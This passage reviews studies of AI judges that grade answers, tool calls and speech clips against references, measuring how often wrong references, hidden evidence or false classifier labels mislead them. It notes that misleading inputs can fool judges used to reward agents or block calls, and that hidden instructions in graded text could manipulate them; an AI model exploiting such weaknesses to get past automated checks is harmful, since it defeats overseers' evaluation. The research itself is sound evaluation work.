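Differences between the question sets fit this account fairly well. GPT-4o's own answer disagreed with the original reference on only 96 of the 1,000 SciQ questions, against 327 for NQ-Open and 355 for PopQA. Its gap with random swaps was largest on SciQ, where its own answers were most accurate, and smallest on PopQA, at 27.1 points. FreshQA fits less well, because GPT-4o disagreed with 44% of its references, more than on PopQA, yet had a slightly larger gap of 32.8 points.

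But a judge does not overrule a reference merely because it disagrees with it. GPT-4o would have answered 355 of the 1,000 PopQA questions differently from the original references, yet its reference-based accuracy with those references was about 98%. Even if all its errors fell on those 355 questions, it followed the original reference in about 94% of its verdicts on them. GPT-4o apparently follows the reference unless it is sure of its own answer and the reference looks absurd.

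GPT-5 disagreed with the original references on 100 of the 1,000 SciQ questions, almost the same number as GPT-4o, so the two models probably have similar knowledge of science. But GPT-5's gap with random swaps was about two points. A judge needs knowledge to recognise a wrong reference, but its training must also affect whether it acts on that knowledge.

Other research supports the idea that plausibility matters. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions alongside passages that agreed with or contradicted what the models already believed. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the answer it already believed 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with it, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. These figures measure resistance to the passage, not whether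 the answers were true.

GPT-5.2 also had trouble following the opposite instruction. When told to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted it than when the passage agreed with it. GPT-5's close adherence in Lee and colleagues' study may therefore depend on the simplicity of the task, which only required comparing two short answers.

Sun and colleagues also tested GPT-4o as a judge on a small sample of 50 responses. Its kappa with human graders, who were checking for agreement with the reference, was 0.79, while the humans' kappa with each other was 0.90. In one case, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference was "Yes." The response said that most sudden tooth pain can be dealt with at home, then repeated advice from a doctored passage to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect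 because the advice was dangerous. This was an error under the instructions, though many people would not want an evaluation to give that response full marks.

Judges seem to draw on outside knowledge only rarely in ordinary grading, where most references are right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its judge, with a prompt adapted from SimpleQA, and compared it with a GPT-5 judge on 4,160 responses. The two agreed on 98.2% of them, and a manual review of the disagreements found that Gemini occasionally drew on outside knowledge.

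### Prompts that strengthen adherence

Lee and colleagues tried four ways to make GPT-4o keep to the reference. The table gives the gap in percentage points for two of the question sets, and a smaller gap means closer adherence.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
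| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Step-by-step, majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The direct instruction told GPT-4o that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and that it should not override the reference with outside knowledge. This narrowed the gap for random swaps on all four question sets, though more than two-thirds of the gap remained on SciQ. It made little difference for plausible swaps.

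The worked examples showed the judge how to grade against a swapped reference. They used a question about the best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, with Gianluigi Buffon as the original answer and two other names as false references. The examples barely helped with random swaps and slightly widened the gap with plausible ones on every question set.

With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap on every set, on PopQA from 10.9 points to 2.3, but with random swaps it widened the gap on three of the four sets, most of all on SciQ. Lee and colleagues argue that reasoning draws out the judge's own beliefs when the conflict is large. In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the response repeated the error, and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the response incorrect. A plausible reference doesn't prompt this kind of correction,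 and writing out the steps probably keeps the judge checking whether the two answers match.

They read 50 reasoning traces from cases in which GPT-4o had followed a random swap under the standard prompt but overruled it when reasoning. In all 50, GPT-4o explicitly set the reference aside in favour of its own knowledge. These cases were selected because the verdict had changed in that direction, so they show how reasoning can lead to overruling but can't be used to estimate how often it does. By the truth-based standard, the change was an improvement. The gap of 66.2 points on SciQ means that about two-thirds or more of GPT-4o's verdicts on those items were factually correct.

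Prompting a model to reason step by step can also have a different effect from using a model trained to do so. On SciQ, the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B followed randomly swapped references far more closely than the ordinary version did, whereas GPT-4o followed them less when prompted to reason.

The prompt's basic wording also matters. With a grading prompt that another research group published in 2023, GPT-4o's gap with random swaps on SciQ was 74.3 points, so its reference-based accuracy with those swaps was at most about 26%. The same model can therefore appear to follow the references fairly closely or largely ignore them on the same questions, depending on its instructions.

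Developers often write prompts that instruct the judge to follow the reference. The grading prompt in *TruthRL* (2025), a study of training models to be truthful, includes an instruction to assume that the reference is always correct. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes the instruction "Do not re-solve the question or challenge the reference." GPT-4o's results suggest that such instructions will make judges overrule the reference less often but won't stop them entirely.

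### Should a judge obey the reference?

Lee and colleagues want judges to keep to the reference. They accept that their swapped references look odd but think this is irrelevant, because a judge that replaces an odd reference with its own belief is no longer applying the evaluator's standard. They suggest training judges on examples where reaching the right verdict requires the judge to set its own beliefs aside.

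The case for following the reference is strongest when the reference is right and the judge is out of date. Suppose a question asks who holds a public office, and the holder changed after the judge's training ended. The answer key has the new name. A judge that relies on its own knowledge will reject the correct response and accept the previous holder's name, so following the reference makes its grades more accurate, whether they are checked against the reference or against the facts.

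*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) also found this problem when it tested models on altered versions of familiar school-level problems. The judge, a version of GPT-4o, was given the correct answers to the altered versions. Without a strong instruction, it still questioned the problem instead of the response, apparently because it had memorized the original. The researchers added the sentence "DO NOT QUESTION THE GROUND TRUTH ANSWER" and described this emphasis as very important.

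However, Lee and colleagues' own results weaken the argument from changing facts. Their judges overruled the reference least on questions about fast-changing facts, where a judge's knowledge is most likely to be out of date, and most on stable facts such as basic science, where a confident judge that contradicts the reference has a good chance of being right. A judge that behaves this way does less harm in practice than the SciQ figures suggest.

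The argument against adherence is that a judge that always follows the reference answers repeats every error in them. Feng and colleagues measured this problem with EVOUNA, a dataset of five AI systems' answers to factual questions, labelled by whether they agree with the reference answers. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 of these answers without seeing the references. By their estimate, about 30% of the sampled answers labelled incorrect are factually correct, while about 4% of those labelled correct are wrong.

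AI judges that saw only the references repeated many of these false rejections. Feng and colleagues tested judges on 26 earlier EVOUNA answers that the labels mark incorrect but annotators found correct. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, while judges that received retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

Newer judges can also trust an incomplete source too much. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to check answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer documents had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new documents, and in some conditions they also saw a line from a record of replacements. For 24 of the outdated citations, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the record, so the line listed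 the old document as still in force.

| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

These figures are measured against the truth, because the publisher's index shows which documents had been replaced. The record is not a reference answer, but it played a similar role, and all four judges caught more errors without it. Shah and colleagues contrast this with Lee and colleagues' finding that judges often ignore a wrong reference. A likely reason for the difference is that a missing entry looks normal and "in force" is a plausible status, whereas a reference naming Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy is absurd.

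When the researchers called the line an unverified note, or warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude recovered most of the catches they had lost, though Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. With these changes, the judges also raised more false alarms about older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" did not help, even though the new wording was true.

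A judge is therefore unsafe whether it follows the reference strictly or ignores it completely, as Sun and colleagues also conclude. They add that training a judge to follow its context more closely may make it easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in the text it grades.

Feng and colleagues propose a compromise called FactForm. The judge normally accepts a response that matches the reference. If it does not match, the judge consults a short note that a model has compiled from Wikipedia. The model writes the note from the question alone, so the response cannot influence it. If the note does not settle the matter, the judge uses its own knowledge.

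On the newly labelled answers, FactForm had a lower truth-based error rate than the best judge that saw only the references (7.7% against 11.2%, averaged equally over correct and incorrect answers). It penalised correct answers much less (8.2% against 19.8%) but gave more credit to incorrect ones (7.3% against 2.7%). The rates are averages of graded scores, so partial credit counts as a partial error. On answers that EVOUNA had marked correct, the reference-only judge did better. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that matching is hard to beat when references are complete and current.

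FactForm is better suited to incomplete references than to false ones. If the reference gives 126 UC schools and a response says 10, the judge would look for independent evidence and could accept the response. If the response also says 126, the judge gives it full marks for matching the reference, without consulting the note on that point. A separate check for factual errors could still lower the score, but only if the judge detects that the reference is wrong.

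## Tool calls checked against a reference with one wrong value

Lee and colleagues' judges overruled a reference mainly when it contradicted something they had learned well. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues studied a task where general knowledge often doesn't help, because the right answer depends on what happened earlier in a conversation. In this task, an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by operating software) calls a software function, and a judge checks each value the agent passes to the function. Developers use such judges to reward agents during training and to stop wrong calls before they run.

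The judge scores each proposed value from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues treat each benchmark's correct call as the truth, so their figures below are based on that call even where the judge received a wrong reference.

### A correct value that the judge cannot see

In one task, a user wants to rent a car at Perth Airport and return it at Brisbane Airport. The agent searches for rentals, then calls a function named Vehicle_Details with the car ID 657356933, which it correctly took from the search results. The results run to 8,560 characters, but the judges see only the first 1,000, and the ID appears at character 2,946. All four judges scored the call below 0.5. Ma and colleagues shortened the results on purpose, because working agents often do the same to save space.

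The task comes from *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of multi-step function calls. Ma and colleagues tested seven judges on it. Five are ordinary language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The other two, CLM and Jev, are "System One" models, which return a probability without writing any text. With each judge's cutoff set so that it accepted 80% of all correct values, the acceptance rate was 56 to 81 percentage points lower for correct values that the shortening had removed than for those the judge could see.

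Missing text explains only part of the problem. Some function settings have default values, which apply when the user doesn't mention them. For example, one user asks for a picture of a man in a red dress without specifying the quality, so the correct quality setting is the default, "high". The judges could read the defaults in the functions' descriptions, but they accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 points less often than correct values that appeared in the request.

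A follow-up tested four judges on 142 correct defaults. Adding a line that repeated the default and listed any related words in the request changed acceptance by at most about 6 points. A reference explaining that the default applied raised acceptance to between 73% and 88%. The judges apparently needed the conclusion to be written out. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports a similar weakness in Jev, which came within three points of GPT-6 when it could read the verdict directly from the text but fell further behind when it had to work the verdict out.

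### A reference written from the full history

Ma and colleagues' remedy, DeRef, uses a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, to write the reference. This model reads the whole history and the function's description but not the proposed value. In at most three sentences, it writes what the value should be and where it comes from, or that the history does not determine the value. For the rental car, it wrote that the ID should be 657356933 and that this ID came from the search results. All four judges then accepted the ID.

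The judge still sees the shortened history, with the reference added under the heading "Expected value (written before seeing the proposed value):". It answers the question "Is this the correct value for this parameter, given the question?" Unlike Krumdick and colleagues' prompt, neither the heading nor the question states that the reference is always correct.

The researchers also used two other benchmarks. FC-RewardBench contains single requests with no earlier calls, each paired with a correct call and a wrong call from a real model. The third benchmark, from *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), has 800 expert-annotated examples of financial tasks. The table shows the AUROC for telling correct values from wrong ones, without and with the reference.

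| Judge | ComplexFuncBench | FC-RewardBench | FinTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 63.4% → 85.6% | 72.5% → 89.6% | 83.4% → 89.1% |
| Jev | 75.0% → 88.7% | 90.8% → 93.3% | 89.1% → 93.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% → 83.1% | 78.8% → 89.5% | 85.2% → 92.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.9% → 95.1% | 92.0% → 93.4% | 89.3% → 92.3% |

These gains include cases where the reference was wrong or didn't specify the value, so they reflect how the method performs in practice. They depend on the reference writer seeing more than the judge. When judges wrote their own references from the shortened history, AUROC rose by at most 3 points.

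Giving the judge the full history helped less than giving it the reference. On ComplexFuncBench, Qwen3.8-27B reached 85.5% with the full history alone and 90.3% when it could also reason before answering. With the full history and a reference, it reached 96.0% without reasoning and slightly less, 94.7%, with it.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports similar gains outside tool calls. Fourteen System One judges chose the better of two responses to difficult questions with checkable answers. With references written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6, eleven agreed with the benchmark's labels on 90% to 93% of the pairs. Jev's agreement rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. On another benchmark, where many questions have no single right answer, eleven of the fourteen judges did worse with a reference than with a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

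### Replacing one value in the reference

To find out what happens when such a reference is wrong, Ma and colleagues selected 332 references from ComplexFuncBench, 417 from FC-RewardBench and 500 from FinTrace that named the correct value. In each reference, they replaced that value with a wrong one proposed for the same argument and left the rest of the text unchanged.

In one case, a user asks for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon. The original reference correctly gives 17:00 and quotes the words "5 in the afternoon". The altered reference gives 15:00, which a real model had proposed, but keeps the quote and so contradicts itself. The table shows how the judges scored 17:00 and 15:00.

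| Judge | No reference: 17:00 | No reference: 15:00 | Right reference: 17:00 | Right reference: 15:00 | Wrong reference: 17:00 | Wrong reference: 15:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Jev | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Jev is the clearest case. Without a reference, it accepted 17:00 and firmly rejected 15:00, so it could solve the problem. The altered reference reversed both verdicts. Qwen3.8-27B, the largest judge, preferred 15:00 even without a reference.

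This example is extreme. Ma and colleagues drew it from the 14 cases, out of 749 on ComplexFuncBench and FC-RewardBench, in which all four judges reversed both verdicts. The overall effect on those two benchmarks was still large. With a cutoff of 0.5, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points and acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58 points, depending on the judge and benchmark. AUROC fell from 92–99.9% to 43–78%.

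The judges did not always follow the new value, since doing so would have given an AUROC of 0%. But at the lower end of the range, they were no better than chance at telling correct values from wrong ones.

The altered references also changed verdicts that the judges had got right without a reference. Acceptance fell by 11 to 54 points among correct values that a judge had accepted on its own, and rose by 11 to 51 points among wrong values that it had rejected. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, being able to answer a question also did little to protect judges from a wrong reference, but the prompt told them to trust the reference.

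False acceptances are also much more common here than in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, because the judge has to grade the same wrong value that the altered reference contains. This can happen in practice when the model that writes the reference makes the same mistake as the agent.

### Why the judges resisted more on FinTrace

On FinTrace, acceptance of wrong values rose by at most 20 points, and AUROC stayed between 80% and 99.8%. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference from the other two benchmarks to how they made the wrong values. The other two use mistakes by real models, which tend to be believable. For FinTrace, the researchers changed correct calls by rule, taking a company's stock symbol from another query, moving a year by one to three years, or switching between annual and quarterly reports. Even without a reference, the judges accepted at most 11% of these values.

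Many of the errors are also easy to check, because in almost half of the wrong calls (1,099 of 2,334) the user's request stated the original values that the researchers had changed. In a hypothetical case where the request asks about 2023 and the altered reference gives 2021, the judge can still read the right year in the request. Lee and colleagues' judges also resisted implausible references more than plausible ones.

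With the altered references on FinTrace, three of the four judges accepted correct values 26 to 73 points less often, even though AUROC was high. Jev's acceptance fell by only 3 points. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a wrong reference lowers the correct value's score from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises the wrong value's score from 0.1 to 0.3. The correct value still ranks higher, so AUROC is unaffected, but a judge with a cutoff of 0.5 now rejects both. A guard using that cutoff would block many correct calls.

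### Hiding the source and leaving a wrong value visible

A judge can also favor a wrong value when no reference lists it as correct. Ma and colleagues took 257 requests from FC-RewardBench and moved one correct value from each request into a list of eight saved items, presented as the result of an earlier call. The rewritten request identified the right item by a property that no other item had. The right item came second in one version of the list, where the judge could see it, and last in the other, beyond the 1,000-character limit. In both versions, a wrong item was visible at the top.

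When the right item was visible, the judges' AUROC was between 92% and 99.9%. Hiding it reduced AUROC to between 40% and 49%. AUROC was between 27% and 40% when the correct value was compared only with the wrong value at the top of the list, so the judges usually preferred that wrong value. They could not have confirmed the correct value, but they had some reason to doubt the visible one because it lacked the property named in the request. With references written from the full history, all four judges scored at least 98%. The three that could read the full history did just as well without a reference.

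Another test added passages from the history that contained the proposed value, whether or not it was right. These passages raised every judge's average score for 59 wrong values. CLM, Jev and Qwen3-8B then accepted between 28 and 49 of them, but Qwen3.8-27B accepted only 2. The larger model apparently did not treat a value's presence in the history as proof that it was right for the call. It was much easier to mislead with a reference that stated the wrong value outright, as in the alarm example.

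### Errors in references written by another model

The reference writer also makes its own mistakes. Ma and colleagues counted how often it named as correct the same wrong value that the judge was about to check. They then repeated the count with a writer that could see the proposed value.

| Benchmark | Wrong values | Named by a writer that did not see the value | Named by a writer that saw it |
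|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexFuncBench | 999 | 11 (1.1%) | 66 (6.6%) |
| FC-RewardBench | 769 | 63 (8.2%) | 84 (10.9%) |
| FinTrace | 2,796 | 12 (0.4%) | 28 (1.0%) |

Seeing the proposed value made this error six times as common on ComplexFuncBench, but only a third more common on FC-RewardBench. In eight of ten sampled errors, the wrong value was close to the right one, such as a date one day off or a longitude with fewer digits. The writer probably read the proposed value, found something similar in the history and took it as confirmation. The rates were higher still with RevisEval, an earlier method that uses a model's revision of the agent's call as the reference. It kept the wrong value in 17% of cases on ComplexFuncBench and 21% on FC-RewardBench.

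The judge then repeated some of these errors. On ComplexFuncBench, Qwen3.8-27B accepted 18.4% of wrong values when the writer had seen the proposed value and 8.6% when it had not. However, average AUROC on ComplexFuncBench was 2.7 points higher when the writer saw the value, though it was 2.6 points lower on FC-RewardBench and 0.8 points lower on FinTrace.

The 63 errors on FC-RewardBench matter most for answer keys written by models. In these cases, the model that wrote the reference produced the same wrong value as the agent without having seen it. This almost never happened on FinTrace, where the wrong values came from a rule. Different models evidently share some mistakes, and a judge that follows the reference will accept them. Some of the 63 may not be mistakes, because nobody independently checked FC-RewardBench's labels. Two annotators checked 100 supposedly wrong values from each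 of the other benchmarks and judged that two in each set could also be correct, which makes the benchmark's own answer an incomplete reference in those cases.

### Limits and evidence from larger models

The substitution test covered four judges, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It did not include a large general-purpose model such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus. Two of the four judges were ordinary language models, and they answered without reasoning first. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, reasoning changed how judges treated wrong references, sometimes in opposite directions, so these results may not carry over to judges that reason.

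Qwen3.8-27B wrote the references in all the main tests. A smaller writer, Qwen3-8B, was tested only on ComplexFuncBench with a single judge. Its references raised AUROC from 78.9% to 88.6%, compared with 95.1% with Qwen3.8-27B's. Other writers could make different mistakes or phrase them less persuasively. The acceptance figures also depend on the cutoff of 0.5, which suits some judges better than others. When Qwen3-8B judged ComplexFuncBench without references, it scored many correct values close to zero, and a cutoff of 0.002 was enough to accept 80% of all correct values. AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, and it also fell sharply on two of the three benchmarks.

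In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested a large general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a different kind of wrong reference. Gemini graded whole sequences of tool calls, and the researchers replaced the correct reference sequence in its input with one from another task. On difficult requests, agreement between Gemini's grades and those of a rule-based scorer that had the correct sequence was 78.9% with either the wrong or the correct reference, and 84.6% with no reference. For a smaller judge, QwQ-32B, agreement was between 84.4% and 84.6% in all three conditions.

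The figures give little support to Verma and colleagues' conclusion that Gemini relies on any reference it receives, whatever its content. Most of the graded calls were right, so a judge that followed a reference from an unrelated task would have rejected nearly all of them, and its agreement with the scorer would have been very low. Agreement is also a weak measure here, because a judge that gave every call full marks would have reached about 84.5% on the same requests. Gemini may simply have graded more strictly whenever it had a reference. The result resembles Krumdick and colleagues' finding that unrelated references do less harm than nearly right ones, but it does not show how Gemini would treat a reference with a single wrong value.

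## Speech recordings judged alongside a wrong label

Ma and colleagues' judges often could not see the evidence against a wrong reference, because the researchers had shortened the history. A judge that listens to a recording receives the evidence but may be unable to hear it. In July 2026, researchers published an audit of six audio judges, which are models that take sound and text and that developers use to evaluate voice assistants. The judge heard a clip and received a deliberately wrong label for the speaker's emotion or language.

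### The clips and the follow rate

The emotion clips come from a set of acted recordings that Livingstone and Russo (2018) describe in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*. Twenty-four actors spoke two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", in eight emotional states: neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgusted and surprised. The words give no hint of the emotion, so a judge has to rely on the voice or the label. The actor's intended emotion counts as the truth, but listeners who had only the voice named it 58% of the time for speech of normal intensity and 67% for strong intensity.

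The audit's main measure is the reference-follow rate, the share of wrong labels that the judge repeats as its own answer. A repeated label counts as right by the reference-based standard but wrong by the truth-based one. A judge that doesn't repeat the label can still be wrong, because it can name a third emotion. So subtracting the follow rate from 100% doesn't give truth-based accuracy here, although it did for Lee and colleagues' swapped references.

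A judge can also repeat a wrong label by chance. The corrected rate is

(f − c) / (1 − c)

where f is the follow rate and c is the chance level. With eight emotions, seven are wrong for any clip, and a judge that named one of those seven at random would hit the supplied label one time in seven. The audit's published figures fit this value of c. In one position, Gemini-3-Flash repeated 68% of the wrong labels, so its corrected rate is

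(0.68 − 0.143) / (1 − 0.143) ≈ 0.63

Rates below chance count as zero. For language, the published figures fit a chance level of one third, which implies there were four languages to choose from.

### Results by judge and position

The auditors put the wrong label in four places: an earlier and a later position in the main prompt, the system instruction (which applies to the whole task) and a hint in the grading rubric. The first table gives uncorrected follow rates for emotion and each judge's accuracy against the truth when it had the audio and no label.

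| Judge | Right on audio alone | Earlier | Later | System instruction | Rubric hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 44% | 68% | 63% | 85% | 58% |
| GPT-Audio | 23% | 95% | 45% | 87% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 36% | 77% | 87% | 64% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 30% | 49% | 18% | 57% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 70% | 16% | 41% | 27% | 33% |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 32% | 5% | 25% | 4% | 9% |

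(The auditors print the audio-only figures in a table of follow rates, but they must be accuracies, since a judge without a label has nothing to follow.)

Moving the label changed GPT-Audio's follow rate by 54 percentage points and Gemini's by 27. The auditors conclude that authoritative framing strengthens the effect. That fits GPT-Audio and the two Qwen judges, which followed the rubric hint most, but Gemini followed the rubric hint least and the system instruction most. A developer could not use one judge's results to predict which label position would mislead another judge most.

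Voxtral seems to make little use of the supplied label, whether it is right or wrong. When the label was right, Voxtral gave it as its answer only 32% of the time and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking 25%, compared with 83% to 100% for the other four judges. Voxtral's low rates with wrong labels therefore don't make it a good judge of emotion.

The results for language look very different.

| Judge | Right on audio alone | Earlier | Later | System instruction | Rubric hint |
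|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 99–100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-Audio | 99–100% | 12% | 10% | 12% | 27% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 99–100% | 0% | 4% | at most 33% | 18% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 36% | 15% | 11% | 9% | 33% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 99–100% | 7% | 60% | 34% | 89% |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 3% | 8% | 8% | 4% | 11% |

(The "at most 33%" is the ceiling implied by a corrected rate of zero.)

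Gemini never repeated a wrong language label. GPT-Audio repeated wrong labels less often than the chance level of one third in every position, so its corrected rate is zero. The correction probably hides a real effect, because GPT-Audio identified almost every language from the audio alone, yet repeated 27% of the wrong labels in the rubric. For a judge that can do the task, the natural baseline is its own error rate without a label, which is close to zero here.

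Audio-Flamingo-3 remains an exception after the correction. It followed 89% of the wrong labels when they appeared in the rubric (83% corrected), but only 7% when they appeared in the earlier position. Voxtral's language figures are close to meaningless because only about 10% of its answers were in a readable form.

### A wrong label inside a written description

The audit also tested judges that receive a written description of the recording. Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026) developed this method in *Hearing Between the Lines* because judges that read only transcripts miss the tone of voice, while audio judges are expensive and hard to check. Programs that are cheap to run measure features such as pitch, energy and emotion, and a text model grades from the resulting description, called a "blueprint". With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the blueprint method matched human verdicts on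 68.6% of pairs in one benchmark, compared with 61.1% when the model listened to the audio. On a second benchmark, the figures were 57.0% and 47.5%. The method can therefore help when the programs' labels are correct.

The auditors changed the part of the blueprint that holds a specialist classifier's label. Without that label, every judge performed at the base rate, even though the blueprint still contained the other acoustic features. Every judge matched the classifier's accuracy when given its real label. Apparently the judges copied the label and used almost nothing else in the blueprint.

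A wrong emotion label reduced accuracy, measured against the truth, to nearly zero for five of the six judges. With the recording added, those five still scored 10% or below, while Audio-Flamingo-3 rose to 38%. When the label gave the wrong language instead, four judges were right almost every time once they had the recording. These accuracies varied by at most 3.8 points across random seeds.

The auditors also compared the two kinds of wrong cue on the same emotion clips. The judges heard the audio in every condition, and the table shows how often they gave the wrong label.

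| Judge | Wrong reference only | Wrong classifier label only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 68% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-Audio | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 30% | 91% | 95% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 16% | 52% | 68% |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 41% | 86% | 88% |

Every judge followed the classifier label more often than the reference. This may be because a label that looks like a measurement seems more trustworthy than a bare statement, but the audit does not test this explanation. When both cues were present, they gave the same wrong emotion, so the experiment does not show which one a judge would follow if the cues differed.

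The auditors say that this ordering holds across two independent sets of runs. For five judges, however, the reference figures are identical to the first table's figures for the earlier position, so they add little new evidence. Voxtral's figure is 5% in the first table and 41% in the second, with no explanation in either table.

### Do judges copy what they cannot perceive?

The auditors attribute the contrast between emotion and language to the judges' ability, arguing that a judge ignores a wrong classifier label when it can work out the answer from the audio and copies the label when it can't. The results broadly support this explanation. Four judges recognised languages almost perfectly and rejected wrong language labels in the blueprint, and Audio-Flamingo-3, the best judge of emotion, was also the only one to recover on emotion.

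The two judges that were weak at identifying language fit poorly with the idea that judges copy the label when they can't hear the answer. Such a judge would have scored close to zero with a wrong label. Instead, Voxtral's accuracy rose from 3% with audio alone to 72% with audio and a wrong label in the blueprint, and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking's rose from 36% to 64%. Random guessing among four languages would give 25%, so Voxtral's 3% suggests that it failed to answer in the required form, not that it failed to hear the language.

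The explanation also fails on individual clips. Gemini named the right emotion on 44% of clips without a label, but when shown a wrong classifier label, it gave that label on 86% of the same clips. Those shares add up to 130%, so Gemini switched from the right answer to the wrong label on at least 30% of the clips. By the same arithmetic, Audio-Flamingo-3 did so on at least 22%. Some of the original right answers were lucky guesses, but guessing among eight emotions would be right only 12.5% of the time.

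When the label was given as a reference, a judge's ability at the task was even less useful for predicting whether it would follow a wrong label. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking was no better than chance at identifying emotion, but it followed fewer wrong emotion labels than Gemini in every position. Audio-Flamingo-3 was better at identifying language than emotion, but when the label was in the rubric, it followed far more wrong labels for language than for emotion. In text grading, too, judges that knew the answer often followed a wrong reference.

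Two attributes are too few to show whether difficulty explains the result, because emotion and language also differ in other ways. Emotion had eight options and language apparently had four. A clip's language is a fact, while its "true" emotion is what the actor intended, which listeners misidentify a third of the time or more. A wrong emotion label can also be nearly right, such as calm for neutral, but a wrong language label is usually absurd, and Lee and colleagues' judges resisted absurd references more than plausible ones. A better test would vary difficulty within one attribute, for example by adding noise to the language clips until the judges could no longer recognise the language. The auditors also call for more judges and harder attributes.

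### Hearing a cue without using it

Results for a third attribute, the spoken words, partly support the auditors. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) paired recordings with transcripts in which one detail was false, such as "five cats" for "three cats". The prompt warned that the transcript might be incorrect and told the models to answer from the audio. Across four models, higher accuracy from audio alone went with less copying of the false text. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on 97.2% of questions from audio alone and followed the false text in 16.6% of conflicts, while Qwen2-Audio was right on 77.9% and followed the text in 63.2%.

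Gemini followed the false text 16.6% of the time when given the recording, which is high for a model that recognizes speech so well. When Billa replaced the recording with an automatic transcript and kept the false text, the rate fell to 1.6%. The transcript and the recording contained much the same information, but Gemini used that information less reliably as audio.

False descriptions could make older models answer almost every question wrong about sounds they otherwise identified well. In *When Audio and Text Disagree*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about everyday sounds and gave them false descriptions of those sounds, with a warning that the text might be inaccurate. Qwen-Audio-Chat's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 1.7%. The accuracy of Audio-Flamingo2, a predecessor of the judge in the audit, fell from 68.0% to 35.3%.

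In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier to read the speaker's gender from Qwen2-Audio's internal activity. The classifier recovered the gender perfectly, right up to the point where the sound enters the language model, yet Qwen2-Audio followed false text about the speaker in 94.9% of cases. The model could use the gender information when the researchers blocked its middle layers from drawing on the false claim as it wrote a free description. The share of descriptions repeating the claim then fell from 100% to 43%, and 57% named the right gender.

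A similar gap appears with emotion, including in models from the audit. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) tested four models, including Audio-Flamingo-3, on emotion and on whether a sentence was a question. In eight of eleven combinations of model and task, the right category was readable from the model's internal state. In seven of those eight, the model's answers reflected the voice less than they reflected a written note giving the same information.

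*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tested Gemini-3-Flash as a judge by asking it to choose the reply that suited a speaker's tone. On 25% of the items, it chose the wrong reply after hearing the clip, even though it could name the emotion and could pick the right reply when told the emotion in writing. The test had no wrong labels, so a judge can fail to use what it hears even when no label contradicts it.

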